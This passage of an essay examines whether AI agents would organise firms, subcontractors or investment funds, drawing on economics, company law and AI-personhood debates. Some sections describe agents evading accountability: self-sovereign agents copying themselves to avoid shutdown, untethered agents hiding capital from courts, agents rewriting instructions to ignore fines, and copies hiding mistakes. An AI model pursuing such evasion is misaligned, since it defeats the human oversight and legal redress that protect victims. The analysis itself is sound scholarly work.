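Thorstad also showed that the theorem's results depend on how one divides the world into states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most assignments of rewards favour entering it. But describing a dead end in more detail shouldn't make it more attractive. Listing a thousand kinds of company as separate states could similarly make founding a company look like the best choice under most assignments of rewards.

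### Four missing premises

Suppose, despite these objections, that an agent does want more resources. It still needs a reason to get them through an institution. At least four further premises matter:

1. The task is too large or too urgent for one process.
2. Somebody else has a skill, an asset or capital that the agent lacks.
3. Trading for it costs less than making copies, building the skill or taking the resource.
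4. Something makes the parties keep their promises.

An agent has a reason to organise subagents if a task is too large for one process, and the group comes to resemble a firm if the work continues. Subcontracting can make sense even for a small task, but only if somebody else has what the agent lacks, trade is the cheapest way to get it, and there is some assurance that the contractor will deliver. To raise a fund, an agent also needs a reason to manage more money than it has, such as the fixed costs of research, and people with spare capital. Funds depend especially on promises, because investors hand over their money long before they can expect any back.

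To see how much each premise matters, suppose a client will pay an agent $30,000 for a database of 3,000 old property records, which the agent already has as scans. One process can handle 100 records a day at a computing cost of $1 per record, so it can finish in 30 days for $3,000. If the client is happy to wait 30 days, the agent should work alone. If the client needs the database in three days, the agent needs ten copies working at once. Suppose coordinating them costs $2,000.

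Suppose the agent again has 30 days, but the records are in an old handwriting that it can't read. An expert would transcribe them for $8,000, and finding and checking the expert would cost another $1,000. Training a program to read the handwriting would cost $15,000. The agent should hire the expert, unless training becomes cheaper than hiring or the agent can't rely on the expert.

| Situation | Best arrangement | Profit |
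|---|---|---|
| Readable records, 30 days | One process | $27,000 |
| Readable records, 3 days | Ten copies | $25,000 |
| Old handwriting, 30 days | Hire the expert | $18,000 |
| The same, but training costs $5,000 | Train a program | $22,000 |
| Old handwriting, but half of experts take the money and vanish | Train a program for $15,000 | $12,000 |

In the last row, hiring would bring in only $4,500 on average, because the agent would complete the job only half the time but would pay the expert's fee and the $1,000 either way. The agent wants money equally in every row, but the best arrangement changes with the deadline, the price of training and the reliability of experts.

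The agent might also steal. If a university had already transcribed the records and the agent could break into its computers for $500, theft would bring in $26,500, more than any honest way of dealing with the handwriting. An agent that cared only about money would steal unless it expected a large enough penalty. Trade therefore depends on enforcement or on the agent caring about something besides money, as Thorstad does.

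None of these cases leads to a fund. Even if the agent had only $4,000 and the expert wanted to be paid upfront, an advance from the client or a short-term loan would be enough. A fund would be worthwhile only if the agent had many such opportunities, several people willing to finance them, and terms at least as good as a lender's.

### Selection and imitation

Firms could spread among AI agents even if no agent had ever made this kind of calculation. In Alchian's account of competition, businesses with a useful habit outlast the others. This requires variety to begin with and some way for the habit to persist, and software could preserve habits very easily. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen asking why excellent corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that corporations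 consist of people, who can't be copied. Patel expects that AI firms can be copied and will therefore evolve much faster.

Suppose 5% of AI-run shops use subcontractors. In each round, 90% of these shops survive, compared with 80% of the rest, and owners replace the failures with copies of randomly chosen survivors. The ratio of shops with subcontractors to shops without them grows by an eighth each round, so after 25 rounds about half of all shops use subcontractors.

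Exact copying also makes the result harder to interpret. A copied shop inherits the original's subcontractors along with its website design and email style. If one successful shop leaves thousands of copies, all of its habits become common, including those that lose money. The spread of subcontracting would be better evidence that it gives shops an advantage if it started from several unrelated shops.

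The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell offered a different explanation in 1983, when they asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They described three pressures that can make organisations alike without making them more efficient. Laws and powerful partners can require a particular form. Organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that seem successful. Professionals with similar training bring the same ideas to every employer. In one of their examples, the Japanese government of the late nineteenth century modelled its courts and army on France's and its navy and postal system on Britain's.

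All three pressures could affect AI agents. Language model training is the closest match to professional training, because many agents run on a few models trained on much the same business books. If a hundred agents running on one model all appoint a chief executive, they may be repeating what the model learned in training rather than independently discovering that a chief executive is useful.

Advice that a language model recalls from its training data can still be correct. Human firms have survived a good deal of competition, and an agent saves effort by starting from what it has read. But many features of human organisations exist because people sleep, quit, get bored or can remember only so much. An agent that gives its subagents job titles, weekly meetings and a fixed working day is probably copying human firms, since most of these solve problems that subagents don't have. An unfamiliar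 arrangement that suits software, such as running 500 copies for ten minutes and keeping only their notes, would be better evidence that the agent had worked out what to do.

### Forecasts of AI-run businesses

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is about "ems", which are computer emulations of particular human brains. Because anyone with the hardware can copy a willing worker, competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running an em. Many ems are short-lived copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire. Hanson expected firms to continue, but also expected copies of the same person to form clans whose members trust each other more than they trust outsiders. He thought clans would be a natural unit for finance and legal liability. If he is right, workers that are easy to copy would be able to raise money from their own clans, and might need less from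 strangers.

Hanson's forecast relies on ems having human minds. Ems remember working for companies and have their own interests, so they bring to their new economy the habits and conflicts of interest that support firms among people. AI agents built on language models might share those habits, since they learned from human writing, but they would not necessarily have the same conflicts.

Some online commentators have debated whether an AI built to trade on markets would rather start a company. One argued that the biggest gains come from building a company around an important product, so a capable trading agent would eventually want to do that. This fits the earlier point that returns fall as a trader handles more money, since a trader that runs out of good trades needs another use for its profits. But an agent that can only place orders can't start a company, and doing so takes skills that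 trading doesn't. The same commentator doubted that machine learning would soon be useful for very fast trading, because large models respond too slowly. Another replied that a slow model could design fast trading programs and adjust them in the background. The model would then be delegating to subagents, which doesn't require outside contractors or investors.

Around 2025, one writer made a more sweeping prediction online that AI would soon run entire businesses. A person would supply the idea and the starting money, and the AI would register a company, invent sales representatives who speak different languages, and talk to investors on video calls using computer-generated faces. The writer expected these businesses to turn to investing next. A critic thought the plan resembled a pyramid scheme and asked what the businesses would sell, to whom, and what the customers would pay with. The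 writer answered that they would sell what businesses sell now, such as construction supplies.

This is a fair answer for the first few AI-run businesses, which could take customers from existing companies. It is less convincing if they replace most workers, because those workers are also customers. The objection concerns how much such businesses could sell in total and has little bearing on how they would organise themselves. The writer also gave no reason why investors would entrust such a business with their money. The company and the investor meetings come from the writer's picture of how start-ups work, much as they might come from a language model's training data.

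Patel's forecast is more detailed, though he put only 25% confidence in it as a rough description of how AI firms will work. He imagines AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. A firm staffed by these systems wouldn't need to recruit, because it could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that had worked well together, and pay only for computing. Copies of the chief executive could replace thousands of middle managers. A central AI would send out specialised copies and later absorb what they had learned, which Patel calls merging. Merging would reduce the problem of scattered information that Radner's theory of organisation tries to solve.

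Patel then asks why such a firm would pay another firm's profit margin when it could copy whatever workers it needed. Following Coase, he expects cheaper internal communication to make firms much larger. But Coase's reasoning also applies to the cost of using outside suppliers, and agents may make them cheaper to find and check. Economists have since begun to model the balance between these two effects. Patel doesn't think one giant firm is inevitable, because a firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses in an outside market help to correct them. He also expects data and other industry-specific knowledge to become more valuable as labour becomes easy to copy. Firms would then still have a reason to trade with each other, because copying an engineer doesn't reproduce a competitor's private data.

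He claims there would be no principal-agent problem among the workers. This assumes that copies share the firm's goal, but training and separate assignments can undermine that. Merging the copies wouldn't necessarily help, because if one had learned to hide mistakes, absorbing its experience might spread the habit.

Patel imagines running 100 copies of Elon Musk, each in a different industry with $100 million in seed money, for a total of $10 billion. If one company paid for all of this from its profits, it would be investing in its own divisions and wouldn't need a fund. Patel also suggests that a firm might give more capital and computing to its best-performing departments. This would do some of a fund manager's work without pooling several owners' money.

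If the $10 billion came from outsiders, they would have to trust the AI systems running the firm. Patel expects the principal-agent problem between shareholders and these systems to get worse, because the AI workers would suddenly know everything while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. The abilities that let such a firm do without employees and suppliers could therefore make it harder to raise money from outsiders.

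## Whether software can own assets and take investors' money, 2000 to 2026

An AI agent can direct a group of copies of itself without involving a court, but a company exists only where a legal system provides for one. Funds depend on the law even more, because investors want to know who else might claim their money while the manager holds it.

### Separating a firm's assets from its owners' debts

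Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) asked in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* what company law achieves that private contracts couldn't. The owners of a business can agree among themselves how to vote, share profits and appoint managers, but it is much harder for them to settle who has first claim on the firm's property, because that affects outsiders who never signed the agreement.

Suppose ten people each put $50,000 into a jointly owned lamp business, and one of them goes bankrupt after losing money on a house. Without company law, her creditors could claim her share of the moulds and inventory, and perhaps force a sale. A supplier who sold to the business on credit would have to watch the private finances of all ten owners. Company law removes most of this risk by giving the firm's own creditors first claim on its property. Hansmann and Kraakman call this priority affirmative asset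 partitioning. In a corporation, the bankrupt owner's creditors can take her shares but can't break up the business by themselves.

Limited liability works in the opposite direction, protecting the owners' personal property from the firm's creditors. It is the better-known feature of companies, but Hansmann and Kraakman consider it secondary. American general partnerships do not give their partners this protection.

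To get the same protection by contract, the ten owners would need waivers from all their current and future creditors. If each had twenty creditors, that would be 200 waivers before the business opened. Each owner would also be tempted to skip some, because lenders charge less when they don't have to sign a waiver, and the other nine owners would share the damage to the firm's credit. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) calls this the dominant theory among scholars of business law.

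The owners could instead put everything in their manager's name, which protects it from their own creditors but exposes it to the manager's. Suppose a manager holds $500,000 for investors, has nothing else, and goes bankrupt with $500,000 of personal debts. If the investors and the personal creditors have equal claims, the investors get back only $250,000, although the fund never made a bad investment. Trust law prevents this by barring a trustee's own creditors from taking money the trustee holds for others. Hansmann and Kraakman note that in countries without trusts, people almost always choose a bank or similar institution to hold their assets, because it is unlikely to go bankrupt.

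Software isn't a legal person, so the money in an AI agent's account belongs to somebody else, usually whoever operates the agent, and that person's creditors can claim it. An agent might work out that a company or a fund is the best arrangement and still be unable to have one. Subcontracting has fewer legal requirements. An agent can hire a freelancer if it has a way to pay and the freelancer accepts the risk.

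### Companies without members

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that American law might already offer software a suitable form. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a flexible kind of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

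1. A founder creates an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and any equipment it needs to the company.
4. The founder leaves, so the company has no members.

The company could then own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and the program would make its decisions. The program needn't be intelligent, but it would have to arrange for a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. The state could still regulate the company or dissolve it.

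The last step, in which the founder leaves the LLC, is the weak one. Matt Scherer argued that courts wouldn't let an LLC continue after its only member had left. Delaware law supports the worry, because an LLC with no members dissolves there unless someone joins within a set period, 90 days by default. Bayern responds with a variant that uses two companies. The founder makes each a member of the other and then leaves both, so each company's only member is the other company. Bayern adds that only one state would need to allow this, because other states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. Pearson's 2026 essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* still describes Bayern's claim as contested.

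The law professor Lynn LoPucki agreed in a 2018 article, *Algorithmic Entities*, that software could control companies, but found this alarming. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so a program could run an ordinary company without officials noticing. Companies can also move their registration, and governments compete for the fees, so a ban in one place would achieve little. LoPucki expected software-controlled companies to do best in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. Bayern quotes LoPucki's warning that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the argument's premises.

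In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent Argentina's Senate a draft law that would create a category for companies run by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that each company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. An agent could therefore start one only if a person agreed to take on that liability. The plan was still a bill in late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) quoted experts who feared it would let AI escape punishment.

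### Human nominees and Terminal of Truths

A person or an existing company can also act as the agent's nominee, holding the assets and carrying out its decisions. The nominee can open a bank account, sign contracts and appear in court, so the arrangement works today. But the agent has no legal remedy if the nominee stops cooperating, and the nominee's creditors can claim the assets unless a trust or company protects them. Pearson points out that an agent might pay a poor person to lend it their name. Victims of the agent's actions could sue that person but would recover little, and the person would have nobody to sue in turn.

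A nominee held the assets of the best-known AI "millionaire", Terminal of Truths. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, describes how the researcher Andy Ayrey created it by training a version of Meta's Llama language model on his conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus, then let it post on the social network X. It repeatedly posted about a joke religion that originated in conversations between language models. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it about $50,000 in Bitcoin.

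In October 2024 an unknown person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, inspired by the religion. An X user invited Terminal of Truths to share a wallet address so that people could send it some, and it gave one. It ended up with about 1.93 million tokens. They were worth just over $1 million on 20 October, when the price reached $0.52, and about $1.35 million five days later, when the price was about $0.70.

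Terminal of Truths could act only through Ayrey, who consulted it first. Ayrey also chose which posts it replied to and held 1.25 million GOAT tokens himself. He planned to give the agent legal authority over its wallet, though software had no legal standing to receive that authority. A year later, a BBC headline described the agent as still "fighting to become a person", and Ayrey was building a non-profit foundation around it. A foundation could at least keep assets held for the agent separate from Ayrey's own, a separation that Hansmann and Kraakman think only the law can provide.

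The case shows that an AI agent can attract money, but it has little to do with firms or funds. People gave the agent tokens, and speculators raised the tokens' price. None of them gave the agent money to invest in exchange for a share of the returns.

### Wallets, blockchain organisations and banks

Cryptocurrency lets software control money more directly. Any person or program with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and Bayern pointed out in 2014 that this requires neither a bank account nor proof of identity. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents their own wallets, identities that don't depend on a human operator, and public records of their past performance.

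A wallet provides some asset partitioning, because the owner's creditors will struggle to take the money without the key. But the firm's own suppliers will find it just as hard. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that a firm needs assets its partners can claim if it breaks a promise, and a wallet beyond the reach of courts doesn't give them that assurance. An agent could lock a payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money when certain conditions hold. This works well if a computer can check the conditions, such as whether a file has arrived, but less well for judging whether a photograph of a lamp is any good.

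In 2016 The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") used smart contracts to raise about $150 million in cryptocurrency, which its investors were to allocate to projects by voting. Within weeks an attacker exploited a flaw in the program and diverted about a third of the money. Most users of the underlying network then agreed to change its records to undo the theft. In 2017 the American securities regulator concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, so its founders should have followed the rules for selling investments to the public.

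An unregistered organisation of this kind can also leave its members personally liable. In 2023 a federal court in California let investors argue that members of bZx DAO were partners responsible for its debts. Registration can prevent this. Wyoming brought blockchain organisations under its LLC law in 2021 (Kashin, 2023), which lets members register their organisation as an LLC but doesn't make an AI agent a legal person.

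An agent faces identity checks again when it needs ordinary money. American rules require a bank to identify at least one individual with significant responsibility for running a company before opening its account, and a company without members or human managers has nobody to name. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars usually check identities too. An agent can avoid both checks by dealing only with people who accept cryptocurrency, but a supplier such as a lamp factory may not accept it.

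The rules for managing other people's money are even stricter. Since April 2026, EU law has required a fully licensed manager of hedge funds and similar funds to have at least two EU residents running the business full-time. An agent can choose such a fund's investments, but people must hold the responsible positions, so even a very capable agent could not set one up without them.

### Who answers for an agent

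Lawmakers have mostly refused to treat AI as a legal person. Pearson recounts that the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017, but the European Commission shelved it. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the people and companies that supply or use AI systems. In the United States, a 2024 Utah law bars government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. The law may not rule out Bayern's method, because that method makes the company the legal person, not the software that runs it.

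Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make agents accountable. One is to require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered human or company that is responsible for whatever it does. This is simple, but courts are reluctant to hold people responsible for actions they couldn't foresee or control, and an instruction like "make $1 million" leaves the agent many choices. The other is to give agents legal personhood, as the law did for corporations. An agent could then be a party to a lawsuit, but it would need its own assets for a court to seize.

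The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar objection to Milei's plan, asking what anyone could do to an agent with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei answered that bankruptcy or liquidation could deter an agent that valued its survival or resources. Pearson examines a version of this idea for "untethered" agents, which nobody can usefully trace to an accountable person or company. An agent might become untethered if its owner died, set it free or hid behind an empty company. Requiring it to hold capital would give it something to lose and might help compensate its victims. Pearson sets three conditions for this to work.

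The agent must have a persistent identity. This is difficult because an agent is roughly a program that repeatedly calls a language model, and its operator can change the model, the program or the memory. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose a company with a cryptographic key, so that anyone who signs with the key acts for that company. Pearson objects that the company might not be what made the decision, and that an agent might abandon the company and start another. The proposal also assumes an identifiable human owner, which an untethered agent lacks.

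The agent must also value money. Pearson expects that most agents will, because they need computing to keep running, but acknowledges that an agent might rewrite its own instructions to ignore fines.

Finally, a legal system must be able to threaten the agent's assets. Required capital deters the agent only if it can't move that capital or leave it behind. For example, suppose an agent with $10,000 could make $30,000 by an action that causes $200,000 of harm, with a 50% chance that a court then takes everything it has. Acting leaves it with $20,000 on average, so an agent that cares only about its average balance goes ahead. An agent with $100,000 would be left with $65,000 on average and should hold back. But if it could first hide $90,000 in another wallet, acting would leave it with $110,000 on average, so it would go ahead.

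Pearson suggests that computing providers could refuse to serve unregistered agents, which would make hiding harder. But an agent that needs capital to register would have to earn it while unregistered or borrow it. Pearson concludes that capital requirements might make mostly well-behaved agents more careful, but probably wouldn't stop malicious ones. The requirements could also favour the agents that care most about money.

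*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that would be even harder to hold to account. A self-sovereign agent earns enough to pay for its own computing, copies itself to other machines so that no single company can easily shut it down, and adapts as conditions change. The computer scientist Dawn Song, a co-author, thinks agents could soon be earning money without human oversight, according to CBS News' *AI agents could soon work, earn money and operate without a boss*.

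In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found no agent that fully met their definition. They cited a 2025 result in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard, but models have improved greatly since. They also mentioned one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Such an agent could already subcontract physical tasks to people through the platform RentaHuman.

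Qu and colleagues would consider giving these agents limited legal personality, so that courts could fine them or require them to carry insurance. They warn that people who release agents could use full personhood as a shield, and they would keep those people liable too.

Qu and colleagues also describe three ways to divide the money when an agent copies itself. The copies might share one wallet with the developer, keep separate wallets, or keep separate wallets and pay the developer part of any surplus, much as new agents in the Hayek machine paid their creators. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first. Copies that share a wallet have little reason to bargain with each other, so the developer's choice of arrangement would then largely determine whether the copies resembled a firm or a market.

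## Economists apply the theory to AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Coase compared the cost of doing work inside a firm with the cost of buying it from outside, and AI agents could lower both. One chapter written for a handbook on the economics of advanced AI deals mainly with a lower cost of buying work, which would favour small firms. Another chapter for the same handbook deals partly with a lower cost of organising work inside a firm, which would favour very large ones.

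### Cheaper markets

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity?*, observe that transaction costs consist largely of human work, such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. They think AI agents could do all of this for little more than the price of computing. An agent can ask fifty photographers for quotes almost as easily as one. It can start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental, and run many such negotiations at once.

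Shahidi and colleagues expect "significant shifts" in what firms make and what they buy, but they don't say that firms will shrink. Readers might infer that firms will, because lower transaction costs favour buying. In the lamp business, outside photographs cost $200 plus $60 in transaction costs, and the business could make its own for $230. If agents cut the $60 to $20, the outside photographs would cost $220 in total, and the business should buy them.

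But transaction costs may not fall that far. Price differences between sellers mostly persisted after the internet arrived, though many economists had expected easy comparison to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to respond to AI agents by making their prices harder to compare. Agents can also create work for each other. When a tailored job application costs almost nothing to send, employers receive far more of them and spend more on choosing. A platform could charge for each application, but the fee would restore some of the cost that agents had removed.

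Haggling could grow in the same way. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people may want their assistants to negotiate faster and faster, much as trading programs now trade in fractions of a second. If each round costs a hundredth of what it used to, but agents bargain for 200 rounds instead of one, the total cost doubles.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends them for use on its site. A borrowed agent works smoothly with the platform but may steer customers towards what the platform wants to sell. If it steers the lamp business to a photographer who charges $40 too much, the business loses everything it saved on searching.

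### Firms without human limits

Hadfield and Koh start by asking why one big firm doesn't produce everything. Economists have attributed this to slow communication, knowledge that people can't put into words, and workers' tendency to shirk. Hadfield and Koh write that these obstacles seem "intrinsic to humans but not to AI". Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers can in principle give them goals that leave no reason to shirk.

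A firm of agents might also gain from size. Each job produces data that can improve the agents' later work, and every copy in the firm can use the improvement. Suppose one lamp business answers 10,000 customer questions a month and its rival answers 1,000. The larger business gathers as much data in one month as its rival does in ten, but this gives it an advantage only if it keeps the data to itself. If both rent their agents from a developer that trains on all its customers' data, they get the same improvement.

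However, copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two agents check a contract and each misses 10% of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the errors get past both. If one agent is a copy of the other and misses the same errors, 10% get past both. A business made up of copies therefore has a reason to pay an outsider that runs on a different model, even when a copy would be cheaper.

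Differences in error rates can also determine who reports to whom. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Zhong in which each agent in a chain may correct a mistake or introduce one. Suppose 30% of drafts are wrong. Agent A corrects 60% of wrong drafts and spoils 2% of right ones, while agent B corrects 90% and spoils 10%. Zhong's rule divides the first figure by the second, which gives 30 for A and 9 for B, and has the agent with the higher score decide last. With A last, 5.8% of drafts end up wrong, compared with 10% with B last. This order helps even if the agents have no conflict of interest. Hadfield and Koh think people are likely to make the final decisions for now, but that better AI could reverse this.

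### Which cost falls faster

In Coase's terms, a business should do work itself when *M* + *G* < *P* + *T*. Shahidi and colleagues mostly discuss *T*, the cost of using the market, while Hadfield and Koh's argument about firm size is mostly about *G*, the cost of organising the work inside the business. Each could be right about the cost they discuss.

In the earlier example, where the work itself costs the same inside and outside the firm, the firm gained by doing five activities in-house. The table shows how that number changes as each cost falls.

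| What gets cheaper | Cost of a market deal | Cost of organising the *n*th activity | Activities done inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 | $10 × *n* | 5 |
| Markets | $15 | $10 × *n* | 1 |
| Organisation | $60 | $2 × *n* | 29 |
| Both, by 80% | $12 | $2 × *n* | 5 |
| Both, and size no longer adds to the cost | $12 | $2 | All |

When both costs fall by 80%, the firm stays the same size, because its size depends only on their ratio. The last row rests on the much stronger assumption that a firm can organise its thousandth activity as cheaply as its first. Such a firm has no reason to stop growing as long as a market deal costs more than $2.

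Forecasts of giant firms depend on something close to that assumption. Faster communication and willing workers are good reasons to expect cheaper organisation, but they don't show that the cost stops rising with size. Van Zandt and Radner's work suggests that it would keep rising, because a larger firm takes longer to combine its reports and so acts on older information.

Many improvements in AI would also lower both costs. An agent that checks work quickly, for example, can do so whether the work comes from a supplier or a colleague. The savings available only inside a firm come mainly from a shared goal and free access to each other's records. Markets offer their own savings through standard contracts, reliable records of who each agent represents, and cheap payments. Whether firms grow may therefore depend on whether developers learn to give agents a common goal before governments and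 companies build good markets for them.

If *G* and *T* both become negligible, only *M* and *P* matter, and whoever can do the work most cheaply does it. Organisational costs would then not favour a copy over a contractor.

### A sudden jump in size

In *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) try to explain how internet companies came to acquire firms in so many industries. In their model, firms compete in various markets using scarce capabilities, which might include a delivery network or skill at recognising speech. Firms can merge to combine their capabilities, split them between new firms, or obtain capabilities nobody owns yet. An industry is stable when none of these moves would be profitable. Chen and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits on the size of the largest firm in a stable industry. Both limits can jump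 when markets start to value more of the same capabilities.

Hadfield and Koh apply the model to AI. They expect agents to make it cheaper for one firm to hold unrelated capabilities, and they expect the same capabilities to become useful in more markets. At some point the economy would switch suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries.

Random networks, which are simpler than Chen and colleagues' model, can show why a gradual change might have a sudden effect. Suppose 1,000 firms have one capability each, and two firms merge if they own a pair of capabilities that earns more together than it costs to organise together. These pairs are scattered at random. If each capability has an average of 0.5 worthwhile partners, the largest firm will almost always end up with fewer than 30 capabilities. Once cheaper organisation raises the average past one, the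 mergers start to link up, as one firm joins a second, which joins a third. At an average of 1.5, the largest firm ends up with about 580 capabilities while the others stay small.

This example also assumes that a firm pays only to coordinate each useful pair of capabilities, with no added cost for being larger. If every new capability made the whole firm harder to run, as Coase thought, the chain of mergers could stop long before it reached 580.

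Hadfield and Koh point out that large firms need not have market power, and a company active in fifty industries may face strong competitors in all of them.

### Knowledge and secrets

In Garicano's model, workers pass the problems they can't solve to experts. Chatterji and colleagues describe a 2025 version by Ide and Talamàs in which AI turns computing power into additional agents. Autonomous agents can take on their own projects, while non-autonomous agents can only help others with theirs.

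Suppose there are 100 problems, ordered from easiest to hardest. A junior employee can solve the easiest 50, an AI agent the easiest 70 and a senior employee the easiest 90. A non-autonomous agent advises the junior, who now solves 70. An autonomous agent solves those 70 without the junior and passes the other 30 to the senior, who solves 20 of them. Cheap agents can take on far more problems than a few juniors could, so they create more demand for the senior's knowledge, while the junior's wage has to compete with the price of computing. Ide and Talamàs found that autonomous AI raises total output more than non-autonomous AI does, but widens inequality in earnings, favouring the most knowledgeable people. They found that non-autonomous AI helps less knowledgeable workers.

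An agent could organise the work itself only if it were autonomous. In the example, it might run the business and pay the senior, a human subcontractor, for each hard problem. The arrangement would last as long as the senior could solve problems that the agent couldn't.

Chatterji and colleagues also consider AI that surpasses people in most intellectual work and spreads easily, while Shahidi and colleagues leave out AI that knows more than people about everything. AI this powerful might make trade secrets impossible to keep. Suppose a factory that makes lamps for our business has a 10% chance of copying a design worth $5,000, which adds $500 to the expected cost of outsourcing. If any rival's AI could work out the design from a finished lamp, the business would lose its secret whether or not it outsourced, and the $500 would no longer be a reason to avoid the factory.

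Such AI might also let one person run a company worth a billion dollars, as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has speculated. Chatterji and colleagues reply that other people with equally cheap AI could build the same company, so competition could take away much of the profit. They also note that reorganising a company is expensive, especially one with many steps between its inputs and its product, and takes skilled people away from current work. New businesses don't have this problem, so small firms might multiply for a while even if large ones eventually turned out to be cheaper.

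### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines what happens when AI helps to produce more AI. In the model, profit-seeking firms own machines that can make either consumer goods or more machines. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, but its software determines what it makes and copies itself onto every new machine.

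Suppose a machine lasts one round and uses electricity worth 0.5 to produce 1.5 units of output. An efficient machine makes one copy to replace itself and 0.5 units of goods for people. Then a copying error creates a machine that first makes 1.1 copies, which leaves 0.4 units of goods.

If buyers can tell the two types apart, the market can keep the error from spreading. A firm with an efficient machine pays 1 for it, sells its copy for 1, sells the goods for 0.5 and pays 0.5 for electricity, so it breaks even. If nobody will pay for the faulty type, a firm that gets one free earns 0.4 from goods but still pays 0.5 for electricity, so it would lose 0.1 by running the machine and does better to leave it unplugged.

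If buyers can't tell efficient machines from faulty ones, both types get the same electricity. Faulty machines that start as one in a thousand then outnumber the efficient ones after 73 rounds. Machines that make even more copies can spread in the same way, until the economy produces only machines.

Ely and Szentes also considered buyers who see an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine made. They proved that the signal, however precise, can't stop machines that make slightly too many copies from spreading. A machine that makes 1.001 copies spreads slowly, but it looks so much like an efficient one that buyers rarely penalise it. As the excess gets smaller, the expected penalty shrinks faster than the advantage in copying, so a machine with a small enough excess always spreads. In the only stable outcome, human consumption falls to zero.

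People in the model have few defences because they can't repair the software. Commenting on an earlier draft, Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggested dropping constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling every input doubles output, so that copying would get harder as machines multiplied. It also suggested allowing more kinds of contract between people and machines. The second change seems more promising, because the first would slow every machine and would help only if it slowed the self-copying ones more. In practice, people would also notice that they had less to consume, even if they couldn't identify the machines responsible, and could start replacing software long before consumption reached zero.

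Ely and Szentes's machines follow fixed rules rather than optimising, and the rule that produces the most copies spreads, much as useful habits spread in Alchian's account of competition. Similarly, if AI agents that started slightly more subagents than a job needed also passed on this tendency, businesses might fill up with subagents that earned nothing, provided their owners couldn't trace the cost. A large organisation of agents would then be poor evidence that size was profitable.

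### A single conglomerate

*If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the case for large firms to its limit by suggesting that one company might end up owning everything. In its scenario, everyone with money gives it to an equally capable AI agent and asks for the highest possible return. Opportunities are plentiful at first, but similar agents reach similar conclusions and the best markets fill up. Newcomers can't break into industries such as advanced chips, which need huge investments and years of experience. The agent whose capital grows fastest can always outbid the others for the next opportunity or merge with whoever holds it. Because that agent can copy itself, it never has too much to manage.

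A lasting difference in returns would have a large effect. If two agents start with the same capital and earn 20% and 15% a year, the first has about 89% of their combined wealth after fifty years. But returns tend to fall as an investor grows, which would erode the lead. The essay's conglomerate avoids this by moving into new markets, yet it has presumably already taken the most profitable ones. Smaller rivals can also use opportunities too small to matter to a very large investor.

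The essay also predicts that AI will find ways around barriers. If somebody corners the copper market, for example, agents might develop scanning technology to find new deposits. AI could likewise help newcomers enter the chip industry, which the essay treats as nearly closed to them.

The result depends largely on giving every agent the same instruction. A pensioner might instead ask for a safe income. The essay acknowledges that cautious agents would spread their investments, but predicts that they would grow more slowly.

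The final company would resemble a fund, since AI would invest money belonging to many owners. But it would form through mergers after everyone had handed their savings to an agent, so no agent would have to persuade strangers to invest. A reply to the essay warns that the largest shareholders could use their power over laws, prices or even armed force to take everything from the smaller ones. If small investors' agents expected this, they would have good reason to refuse a merger.

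### Economies by accident or by design

The examples in *Virtual Agent Economies* are individual transactions, which look very different from a conglomerate. A robot pays another robot to do a nearby task, and the second robot buys information from an online agent to check whether the price is fair. Two travellers' AI assistants try to book the same room, and one gives it up in return for compensation from the other. Agents doing scientific research pay for access to data and instruments.

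These are all trades between agents with different owners. If one company owned both robots, it could send whichever was nearer. Tomašev and colleagues start with separate owners, so their agents unsurprisingly subcontract and don't form firms.

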